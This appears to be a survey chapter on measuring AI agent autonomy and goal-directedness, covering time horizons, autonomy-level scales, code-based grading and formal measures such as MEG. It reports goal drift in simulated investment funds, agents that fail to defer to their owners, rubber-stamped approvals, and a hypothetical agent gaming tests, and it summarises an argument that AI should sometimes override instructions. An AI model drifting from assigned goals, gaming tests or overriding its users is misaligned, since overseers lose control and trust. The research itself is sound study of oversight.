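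Naam also puts the predicted 80% horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. If the smaller ratios are based on the same internal figures, they imply predictions of about 6.6 and 6.2 hours. Most of the difference between "33 times" and "133 times" thus comes from the prediction. The smaller ratios are the fairer comparison because they match each company's figure with a prediction for the same model.

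Naam made the predictions by converting the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, into a METR-style horizon. METR did not measure these horizons itself, and for the longest ones the conversion extends into a range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable.

The ratio between the predicted and measured horizons also depends on the choice of 80% success. According to Udinmwen's report on the OpenAI study, the agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. If that figure and the 12 minutes describe the same agents, success falls only from 80% to 46% while tasks become 14 times longer. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at a little over two hours. With a slope of 0.6, the 6.6-hour prediction corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 33 hours. The ratio is then about 15 at 50% success, compared with 33 at 80%.

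Such a flat curve suggests that something besides length is causing many of the failures. Critics have objected to Naam that some internal tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks given to the agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of them all. Its 80% horizon would drop from 48 minutes to about 10, while its 50% horizon would fall by only a third.

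Another large share could come from whose working time is used to measure a task. If OpenAI's staff judge how long a task would take *them*, they are like METR's maintainers, who were at least five times as fast as outsiders. Combined with a factor of five from impossible jobs, a factor of five from this difference would make 25, most of the way to 33, even if the agents were no worse at real work than at test tasks of the same difficulty.

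Both factors are suppositions, and neither makes the benchmark a good forecast of what happens in an office. A research manager has to deal with impossible requests, missing context and staff who already know the code, so the 12 minutes may be the more useful number for planning. Naam has good reason to say that nobody should read a METR horizon as the length of job an agent will reliably finish at work. But his ratio doesn't show that METR has overstated what agents can do on its own tasks by a factor of 33, because the two figures probably differ in who sets the times and which jobs count.

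METR doesn't claim that its horizons translate directly into work saved. Its January note says that estimating how much an agent speeds up research would require data on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the output, for instance from screen recordings. Naam also reports a result that such adjustments would not easily explain. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. A fixed difference in timing would not affect the growth rate, just as it doesn't in METR's chart. Four months is a short period, but if the gap keeps widening, benchmark progress is failing to carry over to OpenAI's internal work.

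### A hundred hours of instructions, ten minutes of choice

Even a perfectly measured horizon would be an odd measure of autonomy. Cotra thinks agents have passed 100 hours on some tasks, including writing a compiler, but a compiler's specification settles almost everything about what the finished program must do. Suppose the online shop's manager forwards twelve customer complaints to an agent and asks it to deal with whichever one matters most before the weekend. Choosing might take a person ten minutes, which makes the compiler 600 times the bigger job by task length. Yet to choose, the agent has to decide what "matters" means, whether an angry regular customer outweighs a small legal risk, and whether it should be the one to decide.

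Task length is relevant to independence, because nobody can specify 100 hours of work down to the last step. The agent writing the compiler makes thousands of decisions about how to organise the code. A long horizon is good evidence that an agent can make such decisions without help, but poor evidence about whether it can decide what to do. METR's tasks come with instructions that specify this in advance, and in Claude Code sessions people still make most of these decisions.

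An evaluator could measure the difference by giving an agent the same eight-hour task with a full specification, a one-page summary, or a single sentence about what the customer needs. If success fell from 60% to 50% with less instruction, the agent would be supplying most of the missing decisions itself, whereas a fall to 15% would mean the original score mainly reflected its ability to follow a plan. METR would have to time people on all three versions, since they also take longer when the instructions are less exact. A person would have to judge the results, because a test written for the full specification would fail any sensible design that differed from it.

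## Autonomy levels and inspection of design

An evaluator can assign an autonomy level without running the agent, by checking who plans the work, what the agent may do and when it has to ask a person. METR's time horizon, by contrast, takes many runs to estimate. Autonomy levels are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best-known descendant is the scale for self-driving cars, which runs from no automation to a car that can drive itself anywhere.

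### One request at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines autonomy as how far a developer designs an agent to work without its user, who may be a person or another AI agent. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role. The example for each level uses the same hypothetical agent, with the same model, tools and computer, and the same user request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release.

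- Level 1, operator: The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code while the user analyses data.
- Level 2, collaborator: The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user hands over the reading but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports this and the user decides to skip it. The user can take over any part of the work at any time.
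- Level 3, consultant: The agent plans and does nearly everything, but asks the user which literature deserves a closer look. The user can pause it and request changes, but can't edit its work directly.
- Level 4, approver: The agent shows its plan without inviting comments. It contacts the user only when it needs something like a password or a signature. It chooses a format for the report and asks for confirmation, where a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.
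- Level 5, observer: The agent delivers a finished report with figures. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and has no other way to intervene.

The levels combine who plans the work with who authorises each action, although these can vary separately. The coding agent that repaired the sales report planned the whole repair, like a level 4 agent, but under its strictest setting it needed approval for every command, one of the controls required at level 1. Feng and colleagues would probably rate it low, because they say a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. However, its user does none of the planning that defines an operator. Separate ratings for planning and approval would describe this agent better.

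*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. Its levels rise as users give less input and developers write less of the code. The script that deletes old log files needs no input, but a developer wrote all of it, so it ranks at the top by the first criterion and at the bottom by the second.

### Choosing autonomy separately from capability

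Since the model, tools and computer stay the same in the example, Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose autonomy separately from capability. Nobody built the five versions, though. The example shows that autonomy and capability can vary separately, but not that every combination would be useful. It also assumes a leading model, and capability limits which levels make sense. With a much weaker model, the level 1 version would still save the user some typing, but the level 5 version would deliver a bad report that the user had no chance to correct.

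*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines six levels of autonomy by the AI's role and estimates how capable a system must be before each role becomes practical. It suggests that full autonomy would probably require a general system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults. Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels, but people might still prefer a lower one for teaching, enjoyment or safety. For example, a driving instructor would want a car that the pupil has to steer.

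In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) question the separation on different grounds. They adapt the five user roles to government work and add a second scale for what the agent can perceive and change, which they call "agency" (a narrower use of the word than usual). This scale runs from agents that only reason about text they receive to agents that make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. They argue that the two scales are coupled, because people have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent, so developers should restrict what it can change. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings can run unattended because it can't alter any official record, but one that sends formal notices should wait for an official to start each step.

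This is advice about which combinations are wise, so it doesn't contradict the claim that developers can choose. But if organisations follow it, their most autonomous agents will often be the ones that can do the least damage. An autonomy level would then be a poor guide to risk unless it came with a description of the agent's tools.

The separation is harder to maintain in the *assisted evaluation* that Feng and colleagues propose. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user offers the kind of help typical of level 4, then level 3, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The least help the agent needs to reach it determines the agent's level.

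Suppose the required rate is 80%. An agent succeeds on 70% of tasks alone and 85% when a person can approve or reject its actions, so it is at level 4. The developer then installs a better model, which succeeds on 82% alone, and the agent moves to level 5 although nobody changed its settings. With a required rate of 65%, the original agent would have been at level 5 too. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on capability, and not the level the developer chose. A developer who has built an agent for level 5 would still want to find out that it needs help at level 3.

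### Knowing when to hand over

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that AI teammates should sometimes override instructions, as a guide dog does when it refuses to lead its handler into traffic. She defines six levels of autonomy, which extend the levels for self-driving cars to agents in general.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Mirsky: the agent's independence, with an example |
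|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | No AI | None: a factory arm that repeats fixed motions |
| 1 | Operator | Tool | Support: a grammar checker that suggests corrections |
| 2 | Collaborator | Consultant | Occasional: a robot vacuum cleaner |
| 3 | Consultant | Collaborator | Limited: a surgical robot that calls a surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Approver | Expert | Full, within constraints: a warehouse robot that supervisors can override |
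| 5 | Observer | Agent | Full: a system that runs a farm and revises its long-term strategy |

The labels are easy to confuse because "consultant" refers to the person on one scale and the AI on another, and the two scales put "consultant" and "collaborator" in opposite orders. A contract that limits an agent to "level 3" is ambiguous unless it names the scale.

The scales disagree more deeply about requests for help. Feng and colleagues consider an agent less autonomous the more it consults its user, and a level 5 agent in their user-role scheme has no way to do so. On Mirsky's scale, an agent moves from level 2 to level 3 by gaining the ability to decide when a person should take over. Morris and colleagues similarly assume that a fully autonomous AI can determine when to consult people. An agent that works alone for a month and then asks one well-chosen question could therefore be at the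 top of the Morris scale but no higher than level 4 on Feng's.

Each approach suits a different purpose. A company deciding how many supervisors to hire needs to know how much an agent will involve them. A hospital choosing a surgical robot also needs to know whether it will recognise a situation it can't handle. This is much harder to determine from a design document, because a developer can give the robot a way to call the surgeon without giving it the judgement to call in time.

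*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which Mirsky co-wrote, illustrates this gap. The agents in the study had unrestricted use of their tools, including a command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Even so, the researchers judged that the agents appeared to be at level 2 on Mirsky's scale. The agents sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but they couldn't reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owners, and getting stuck and waiting for help doesn't qualify an agent for level 3.

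The agents' permissions didn't match their autonomy level because an owner can grant access by changing a file, but can't grant self-knowledge that way. The agents also used less freedom than they had. They could have scheduled their own work, but they usually asked for detailed instructions, and one did so even after being told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain some of this, but the researchers still saw no self-directed scheduling after fixing their setup. Agents that often ask for help can evidently still fail to ask when it matters.

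### Scoring the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assess autonomy by inspecting the scaffold's source code. They divide autonomy into *impact* (what the system could change) and *oversight* (how people can monitor and direct it). They grade five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy.

To try the method, three researchers graded ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for systems of one or more agents. The table gives the number of applications at each grade. The last column is Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement between raters that is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree.

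| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only: 0 | Preset tools: 2 | Can run any code: 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment (impact) | Restricted access: 1 | Sealed container: 2 | Internet and host computer: 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed sequence: 2 | Flexible but limited: 5 | No limit: 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults: 2 | Consults on when to stop: 1 | Never consults: 7 | 0.65 |
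| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations: 5 | Logs: 5 | No logs: 0 | 0.47 |

The raters do much of the grading by looking up settings. Each AutoGen agent has a setting for human input with three values, "always", "terminate" and "never", which match the three grades. For the environment, the raters check whether code runs inside a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer. For orchestration, they look for a limit on the number of rounds. An application with no limit gets the highest grade and one with any limit above one gets the middle grade, so a limit of two rounds earns the same grade as a limit of 10,000.

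Overall agreement was 0.64, which is respectable for a first attempt. The low figure for actions looks worse than it is, because κ tends to be lower when most ratings fall in one category. If the individual ratings split 8 to 2 like the final grades, two raters would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a κ of 0.30 would mean they agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for human involvement gives 84%. Cihon and colleagues still found actions hard to grade, because developers can add their own tools or a second framework.

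Some grades required more judgement than searching the settings. In both the Dream Team and GraphRAG applications, one subagent consults a person while the subagents that carry out the work do not. Yet Dream Team got the highest autonomy grade for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest, presumably because the person is a fallback in Dream Team and the main source of input in GraphRAG. A rater has to understand how the whole program works to see that difference.

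The most useful finding for regulators may be that most applications kept the oversight settings that came with AutoGen. One exception, Composio, repeatedly overrode the default and ran code outside the protective container. A framework's makers can therefore influence the autonomy of many products at once through the defaults they choose.

### After the AutoGen trial

Cihon and colleagues wanted to use AI to grade all open-source AutoGen applications by the same method, and to compare the grades with tests of running agents. Later studies have inspected far more software, but they measure somewhat different things.

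*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) used Claude to classify 177,436 published tools for agents into those that read information, those that analyse it and those that change something. Human experts agreed with 81% of Claude's labels. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something grew from 27% to 65% of downloads. The classification covers only the impact half of the earlier scheme. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, not its tools, so the trend shows that agents are gaining more means to act, but not whether they can use them without asking. Downloads also don't measure how often agents call a tool.

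In *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 software projects for loops that start coding agents on a schedule or in response to events, without a person typing a prompt, and found them in 217. An automated search for one feature can evidently cover a lot of code, but it will miss any loops that developers run from outside the project's files.

Rombaut (2026) compared the source code of 13 coding agents on 12 dimensions in *Inside the Scaffold*. The designs didn't fall into distinct types. The number of tools the model could call ranged from 0 to 37, and 11 of the 13 agents combined several kinds of control loop, so any boundary between "middle" and "higher" autonomy would be somewhat arbitrary. Rombaut had to leave out Claude Code and several other products because their code couldn't be inspected.

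None of these studies compared grades based on code with the agents' later behaviour, so it is unclear how well the grades predict it. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a first step that takes few resources, but object that it misses the interaction between agent and user. For example, an inspector with full access to Claude Code's program would find its approval settings, but not which one a particular user had chosen.

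### Levels in rules

Assigning autonomy levels takes little effort. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user roles to 30 widely used products, using public documents and some demonstrations, without testing how the agents behaved. Documents were often the only option because 23 of the products were fully closed source. Feng also helped write the scale, so the index shows that the scale is usable but doesn't test it independently.

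Rules can also use autonomy levels before a product is released. Feng and colleagues propose a certificate scheme in which a developer would submit an agent with evidence that it never exceeds a given level, and an outside body would check this with private tests. The certificate would set a maximum level for one combination of model, tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that could alter a database, they would need to renew the certificate.

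Because each level requires certain controls, an auditor would also know what to check. For example, a level 5 agent must have an off switch. Staufer and colleagues found four products that ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

*Soei* (2026) proposes a more flexible scheme for coding agents, with its own five levels. An agent earns a level for each class of task separately by meeting set targets, and loses it automatically if its results get worse, for example after a change of model. It might be allowed to deliver routine updates unattended but only to suggest changes to the payment system. This seems a better use of capability evidence than the assisted evaluation, because the evidence limits what people permit the agent to do, while the level still describes that permission.

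A single autonomy level rarely fits a whole product. Staufer and colleagues placed ordinary chat at level 1 but "deep research" within the same kind of product at levels 3 to 5. On many business platforms, a person builds an agent at level 1 or 2, and the finished agent runs at levels 3 to 5 whenever an email arrives or a record changes.

The level can also change from one action to the next. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes coding agents whose users can allow a tool, forbid it or require approval each time. Safin and Balta note that adding a checkpoint moves a step towards level 4, and removing it moves the step towards level 5. If an agent runs 30 commands freely and needs approval for 10, averaging them to level 4.75 makes little sense, because the levels give an order but not the distance between them. A rule would work better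 if it set a maximum level for each kind of action.

The gaps between levels also vary in size. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. They argue that the two pose similar risks, although they would get very different results on a safety test that counts only unaided success.

### Approval on paper

An approver who never reads the requests is in practice an observer. The design documents and the code still indicate level 4, because they describe what the person is supposed to do. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem for level 4 agents. Unlike a true observer, though, the approver can start reading at any moment and refuse a single action without shutting everything down. A designed level is therefore best understood as the most control a person could exercise.

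Cihon and colleagues explain that an AutoGen agent set to "always" consult its user may continue without a response after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. Its human-input setting matches the lowest autonomy grade, even though it can keep working while the user is away.

Approval can also fail because there is too much to approve. Lulla and colleagues cite developers who say that agents working overnight can propose more code changes than a team can review, which turns the review into a "rubber stamp". An evaluator can anticipate this problem from the design. If an agent will send 120 approval requests a day and each takes two minutes to read properly, its supervisor needs four hours. A supervisor with only one hour can read at most 30, and the other 90 must wait or be approved unread.

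## Goal-directedness as a measure of agency

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains a system's behaviour. It is one of Bent's five dimensions. Time, compute and step counts show how much an agent did, and an autonomy level shows how freely it could act, but none of these shows whether its actions served a goal. An agent can run for an hour, use a million tokens and complete 200 feedback cycles without pursuing any particular goal. Several researchers have tried to express goal-directedness as a formula, and most of them start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

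### The intentional stance

Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those desires. Dennett held that people are justified in doing this when it helps them predict the thing's behavior.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of several systems. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns on the heating when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. A mechanical description of the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win"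 is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour.

*Active Inference* (2026) uses a stricter definition, based on the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which beliefs and desires must actually cause an action and make it rational. Checking this would probably require evidence from inside the system, whereas Dennett's test needs only behaviour.

### Better than a coin toss

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). A system scores high if its choices are much easier to predict on the assumption that it pursues a goal than on the assumption that it chooses at random:

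MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln *q*(*d*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum covers all the system's decisions. For each one, *n* is the number of options, *d* is the option the system chose, and *q*(*d*) is the probability of that choice under the goal-based prediction. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. Real agents make mistakes, so there is a separate prediction for every level of success at the goal, and the "max" selects the one that fits best. Each prediction is the most random behaviour (the "maximum entropy" in the name) that reaches its level of success, which keeps assumptions about the system beyond the goal to a minimum.

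Suppose a mouse can smell whether some cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8:

goal-based prediction: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

random choice: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

MEG ≈ −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

Scores are in *nats*, a unit of information based on natural logarithms and equal to about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit. A mouse that ignores the cheese scores zero. The 80% mouse gets only 28% of the maximum score, partly because a coin toss would have found the cheese half the time.

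A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, and they note that one could add a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

Scores add up over decisions. If the 80% mouse makes 100 separate choices of this kind, it scores 19 nats, while a perfect mouse that makes only ten gets 6.9. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same decisions for both systems or divide each score by its maximum. Otherwise a system can score higher just because its run was longer, which is also a problem with counting steps.

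The MEG score also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid where wind pushes the agent towards a cliff. When they enlarged the target area, the score for perfect play fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

Thermostats are a problem for MEG. A thermostat that takes a reading every minute and always makes the better choice between heating and not heating scores 0.69 nats per reading, or about 1,000 nats a day. That score rules out chance as an explanation of the thermostat's behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a simple rule.

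### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues compare goals with rules directly. They call a system a *device* if the best description of it is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if the best description is a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [ P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ]

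This approach was tested on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon was a possible goal. The triangle could react only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was over 200 million times as probable as the agent explanation. When it went straight to a nearby balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the agent explanation was nearly 100,000 times as probable, so an inefficient path to a distant goal can be stronger evidence of agency than a direct path to a near one.

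The method gave random movement a 92% probability of being a device, because it has no category for things that are neither agents nor devices. The result also depends on which goals the observer allows. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation was much more probable if the observer assumed a single fixed goal, but the agent explanation was favoured just as strongly if the goal could change along the way.

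### Distance from an ideal agent

In March 2026, Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposed measuring how far a system is from an ideal agent. The ideal combines three terms:

*A* = α × curiosity + β × empowerment + γ × other goals

Curiosity rewards an agent for finding situations it predicts badly, so that it can learn from them. Empowerment is how much information the agent's actions carry about what happens next. An agent with four possible commands, each of which reliably produces a different result, has two bits of empowerment. If the results don't depend on the commands, it has none.

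To score a system *F*, the analyst finds a reward function *R*(*F*) that its behaviour would maximise, does the same for the ideal, and calculates the distance between the two:

*M*(*F*, *A*) = *m*( *s*(*R*(*F*)), *s*(*R*(*A*)) )

The function *s* standardises the rewards, removing differences that don't affect behaviour, such as one set of rewards being double the other. The function *m* is an ordinary distance, and a smaller distance means more agency.

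Kapelko admits that the definition of the ideal has rather weak formal foundations, and gives no scores for real systems. The measure depends heavily on which ideal is chosen. A chess program whose only goal is to win could be far from Kapelko's ideal, while a system that explores and collects options for no further purpose could be close to it. The distance measures how closely a system resembles one theory of what living things want, rather than how well a goal explains the system's behaviour.

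All three methods need information that an ordinary activity log doesn't contain:

| Measure | Standard of comparison | What the analyst has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | Random choice | The options at each decision, the outcomes a goal might concern, and a way to try other behaviour in the same environment |
| Orseau and colleagues | Simple reactions | A record of inputs and outputs, a model of the environment, lists of possible goals and devices, and their prior probabilities |
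| Kapelko | An ideal agent | A reward function that fits the behaviour, weights for the ideal, and a model of how the environment responds |

### Do language models try their hardest?

Tests on language models mostly use simpler measures. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

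Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. A random pair would reach 15.0 cm, the model could reach 17.5 cm if it used all its skill, and it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%. A weak model that does its best scores 100%, so this measure separates goal-directedness from capability better than a success rate does.

Everitt and colleagues gave eight models tasks with three to five blocks and ran each task 30 times. To estimate a model's abilities, they tested the parts of each task separately. One part was to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements, which the model could repeat without limit. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in one case that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each block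 only once.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, and telling them to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. That property may be something other than lack of effort, because developers often train models to be brief and to finish promptly. A model with those habits would take fewer measurements because it was balancing the assigned goal against others. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

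### Keeping a goal under pressure

An agent may start with the right goal and then drift away from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this *goal drift* by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news articles pushed for another, such as cutting emissions. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1, models with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the instructions simply stated the goal, and much lower when the instructions called it the "one and only goal".

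Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and a firmly worded goal. Their score is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Over 30 rounds, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at about zero. The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version.

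Some of this apparent drift may be poor execution. In the harder version, several models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the models had been told to use the whole budget and had recovered fully in other settings. Under either explanation, an agent's score from a fresh start can poorly predict how it will behave when it inherits another agent's work.

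### What the agent thinks the maze looks like

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent took a wrong turn because it lost track of its goal or because it misread the map. To tell these causes apart, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, as it moved through grids towards a target square.

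In one set of grids, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the target every time. Without the door, the agent didn't need the key but still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves, and 75% of them were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model may have learnt from games that keys are worth having.

They then trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Only about 70% of the reconstructed squares were correct, but 82.5% of the agent's moves were the best available on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% on average were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the errors came from the agent's inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from weak pursuit of the goal.

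The 57.9% needs some caution because two of the four directions in an open grid are often equally good, so even a wrong map will make some mistakes look sensible by luck. In mazes, where there is usually one best move, the figure was 37.4%. Altering the agent's internal activity also had little effect on its behaviour unless the researchers altered every layer at once, so they haven't shown that the agent uses the map they found to choose its moves.

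### Longer runs, less consistent failures

If long runs were a sign of determined pursuit, an agent that works for longer should at least fail in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models many times on the same tasks, usually at least 30, and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

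Bias is the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the error that changes. Suppose two coding agents each fail two of a program's ten tests on average. Agent A always fails the same two, so its incoherence is 0%. Agent B has a 20% chance of failing any given test on each run. For each test, its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 80%.

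Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, across science questions, software repairs and safety questions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were again less coherent, although they scored about the same as the shorter ones.

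This is a good reason not to treat running time or step counts as evidence of goal-directedness, but it's weaker evidence about whether models have goals of their own. An agent that always gets the same date calculation wrong has an incoherence of zero, but it isn't pursuing a secret goal.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work and argue that each one depends on such a choice:

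- **Individuality.** An agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. For a coding agent, the boundary could go around the model, or around the model and its scaffold. If the approval rules are inside it, the agent stops to ask. If they are outside, something else stops the agent.
- **Source of action.** An agent must originate its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. But a causal analysis can find an agent or fail to find one, depending on which variables the analyst includes.
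- **Normativity.** An agent has goals. Yet a broken thermostat that always chooses 20 degrees fits the goal of choosing 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Someone has to decide which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptivity.** An agent adjusts its behaviour in light of its goals. A system with a fixed response to every situation does different things at different times, but its responses never change. Whether it adapts depends on which kind of change counts.

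Since agency requires all four, they conclude that it depends on the frame too. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof. The last step also fails for some systems. If a stone fails one condition in every frame that anyone would seriously use, it has no agency in any of them, even if it meets the other conditions in some frames and not in others.

Measurement can also be useful when it depends on a frame. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference, but speed limits still work because everyone agrees to measure speed relative to the road. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest choosing frames by how well they predict behaviour. That rule gives no reason to attribute a goal to the broken thermostat. When the dial is turned to 18, a working thermostat changes what it does and the broken one does not, so "it always chooses 20" predicts the broken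 one's behaviour as well as the supposed goal does.

Evaluators should publish a maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score together with the frame used to compute it, including the goals they considered. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if any goal is allowed, every deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) also raises the problem of how finely to describe a goal. A mouse seeking cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Similarly, an agent that repairs a sales report could be trying to fix the report or to make the tests pass. Both goals predict the same actions until someone plants a faulty test that a correct repair would fail. Experiments like this can only distinguish between goals that the evaluator has thought of.

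They also imagine a maze with no cheese in it. MEG is zero for every mouse there, whether it is searching hard or wandering. An agent looking for a deleted file would also score zero. Arghal and colleagues' approach might help, since it judges actions by what the agent seems to believe.

### Does agency belong to one system?

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject scoring agency at all. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and that it can't be separated from accountability, meaning who may act, who must act, and who has to answer for the result. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's statement that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". On this view, researchers should study when people start to treat an AI system as an agent. They also see a motive behind talk of "increasing agency",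 which lets companies shift blame from themselves to their products.

They are right that no score can settle who is accountable. A company whose agent does damage cannot use the agent's high MEG score as a defence. Their view also fits the fact that users and product settings shape an agent's autonomy.

But whether people treat a system as an agent and whether a goal predicts its behaviour are different questions. The mouse's score is 0.19 whether or not anyone holds it responsible for what it does. Someone who thinks agency includes accountability can reasonably object to calling that score "agency", so "goal-directedness" is the safer name. A measure can also apply to a larger system than the model alone. For example, an analyst could treat a developer and a coding agent as one system and measure how well a goal predicts what the pair does.

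A bad motive for measuring goal-directedness is not a reason to reject the measurement. A company could misuse a score to avoid blame, but a regulator could use the same score to show that a product was pursuing a goal its maker had not disclosed.

### Why companies seldom use these measures

Calculating MEG for a working agent requires knowing what would have happened if it had behaved differently, which is much harder to find out in a shop with real customers than in a grid. There can also be too many alternatives to check one by one. An agent with 100 possible commands at each of 40 steps has 10⁸⁰ possible sequences, and the calculation can be shortened only if many of them lead to the same few situations. MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be infeasible for large problems, and so far they have tried it only on small ones.

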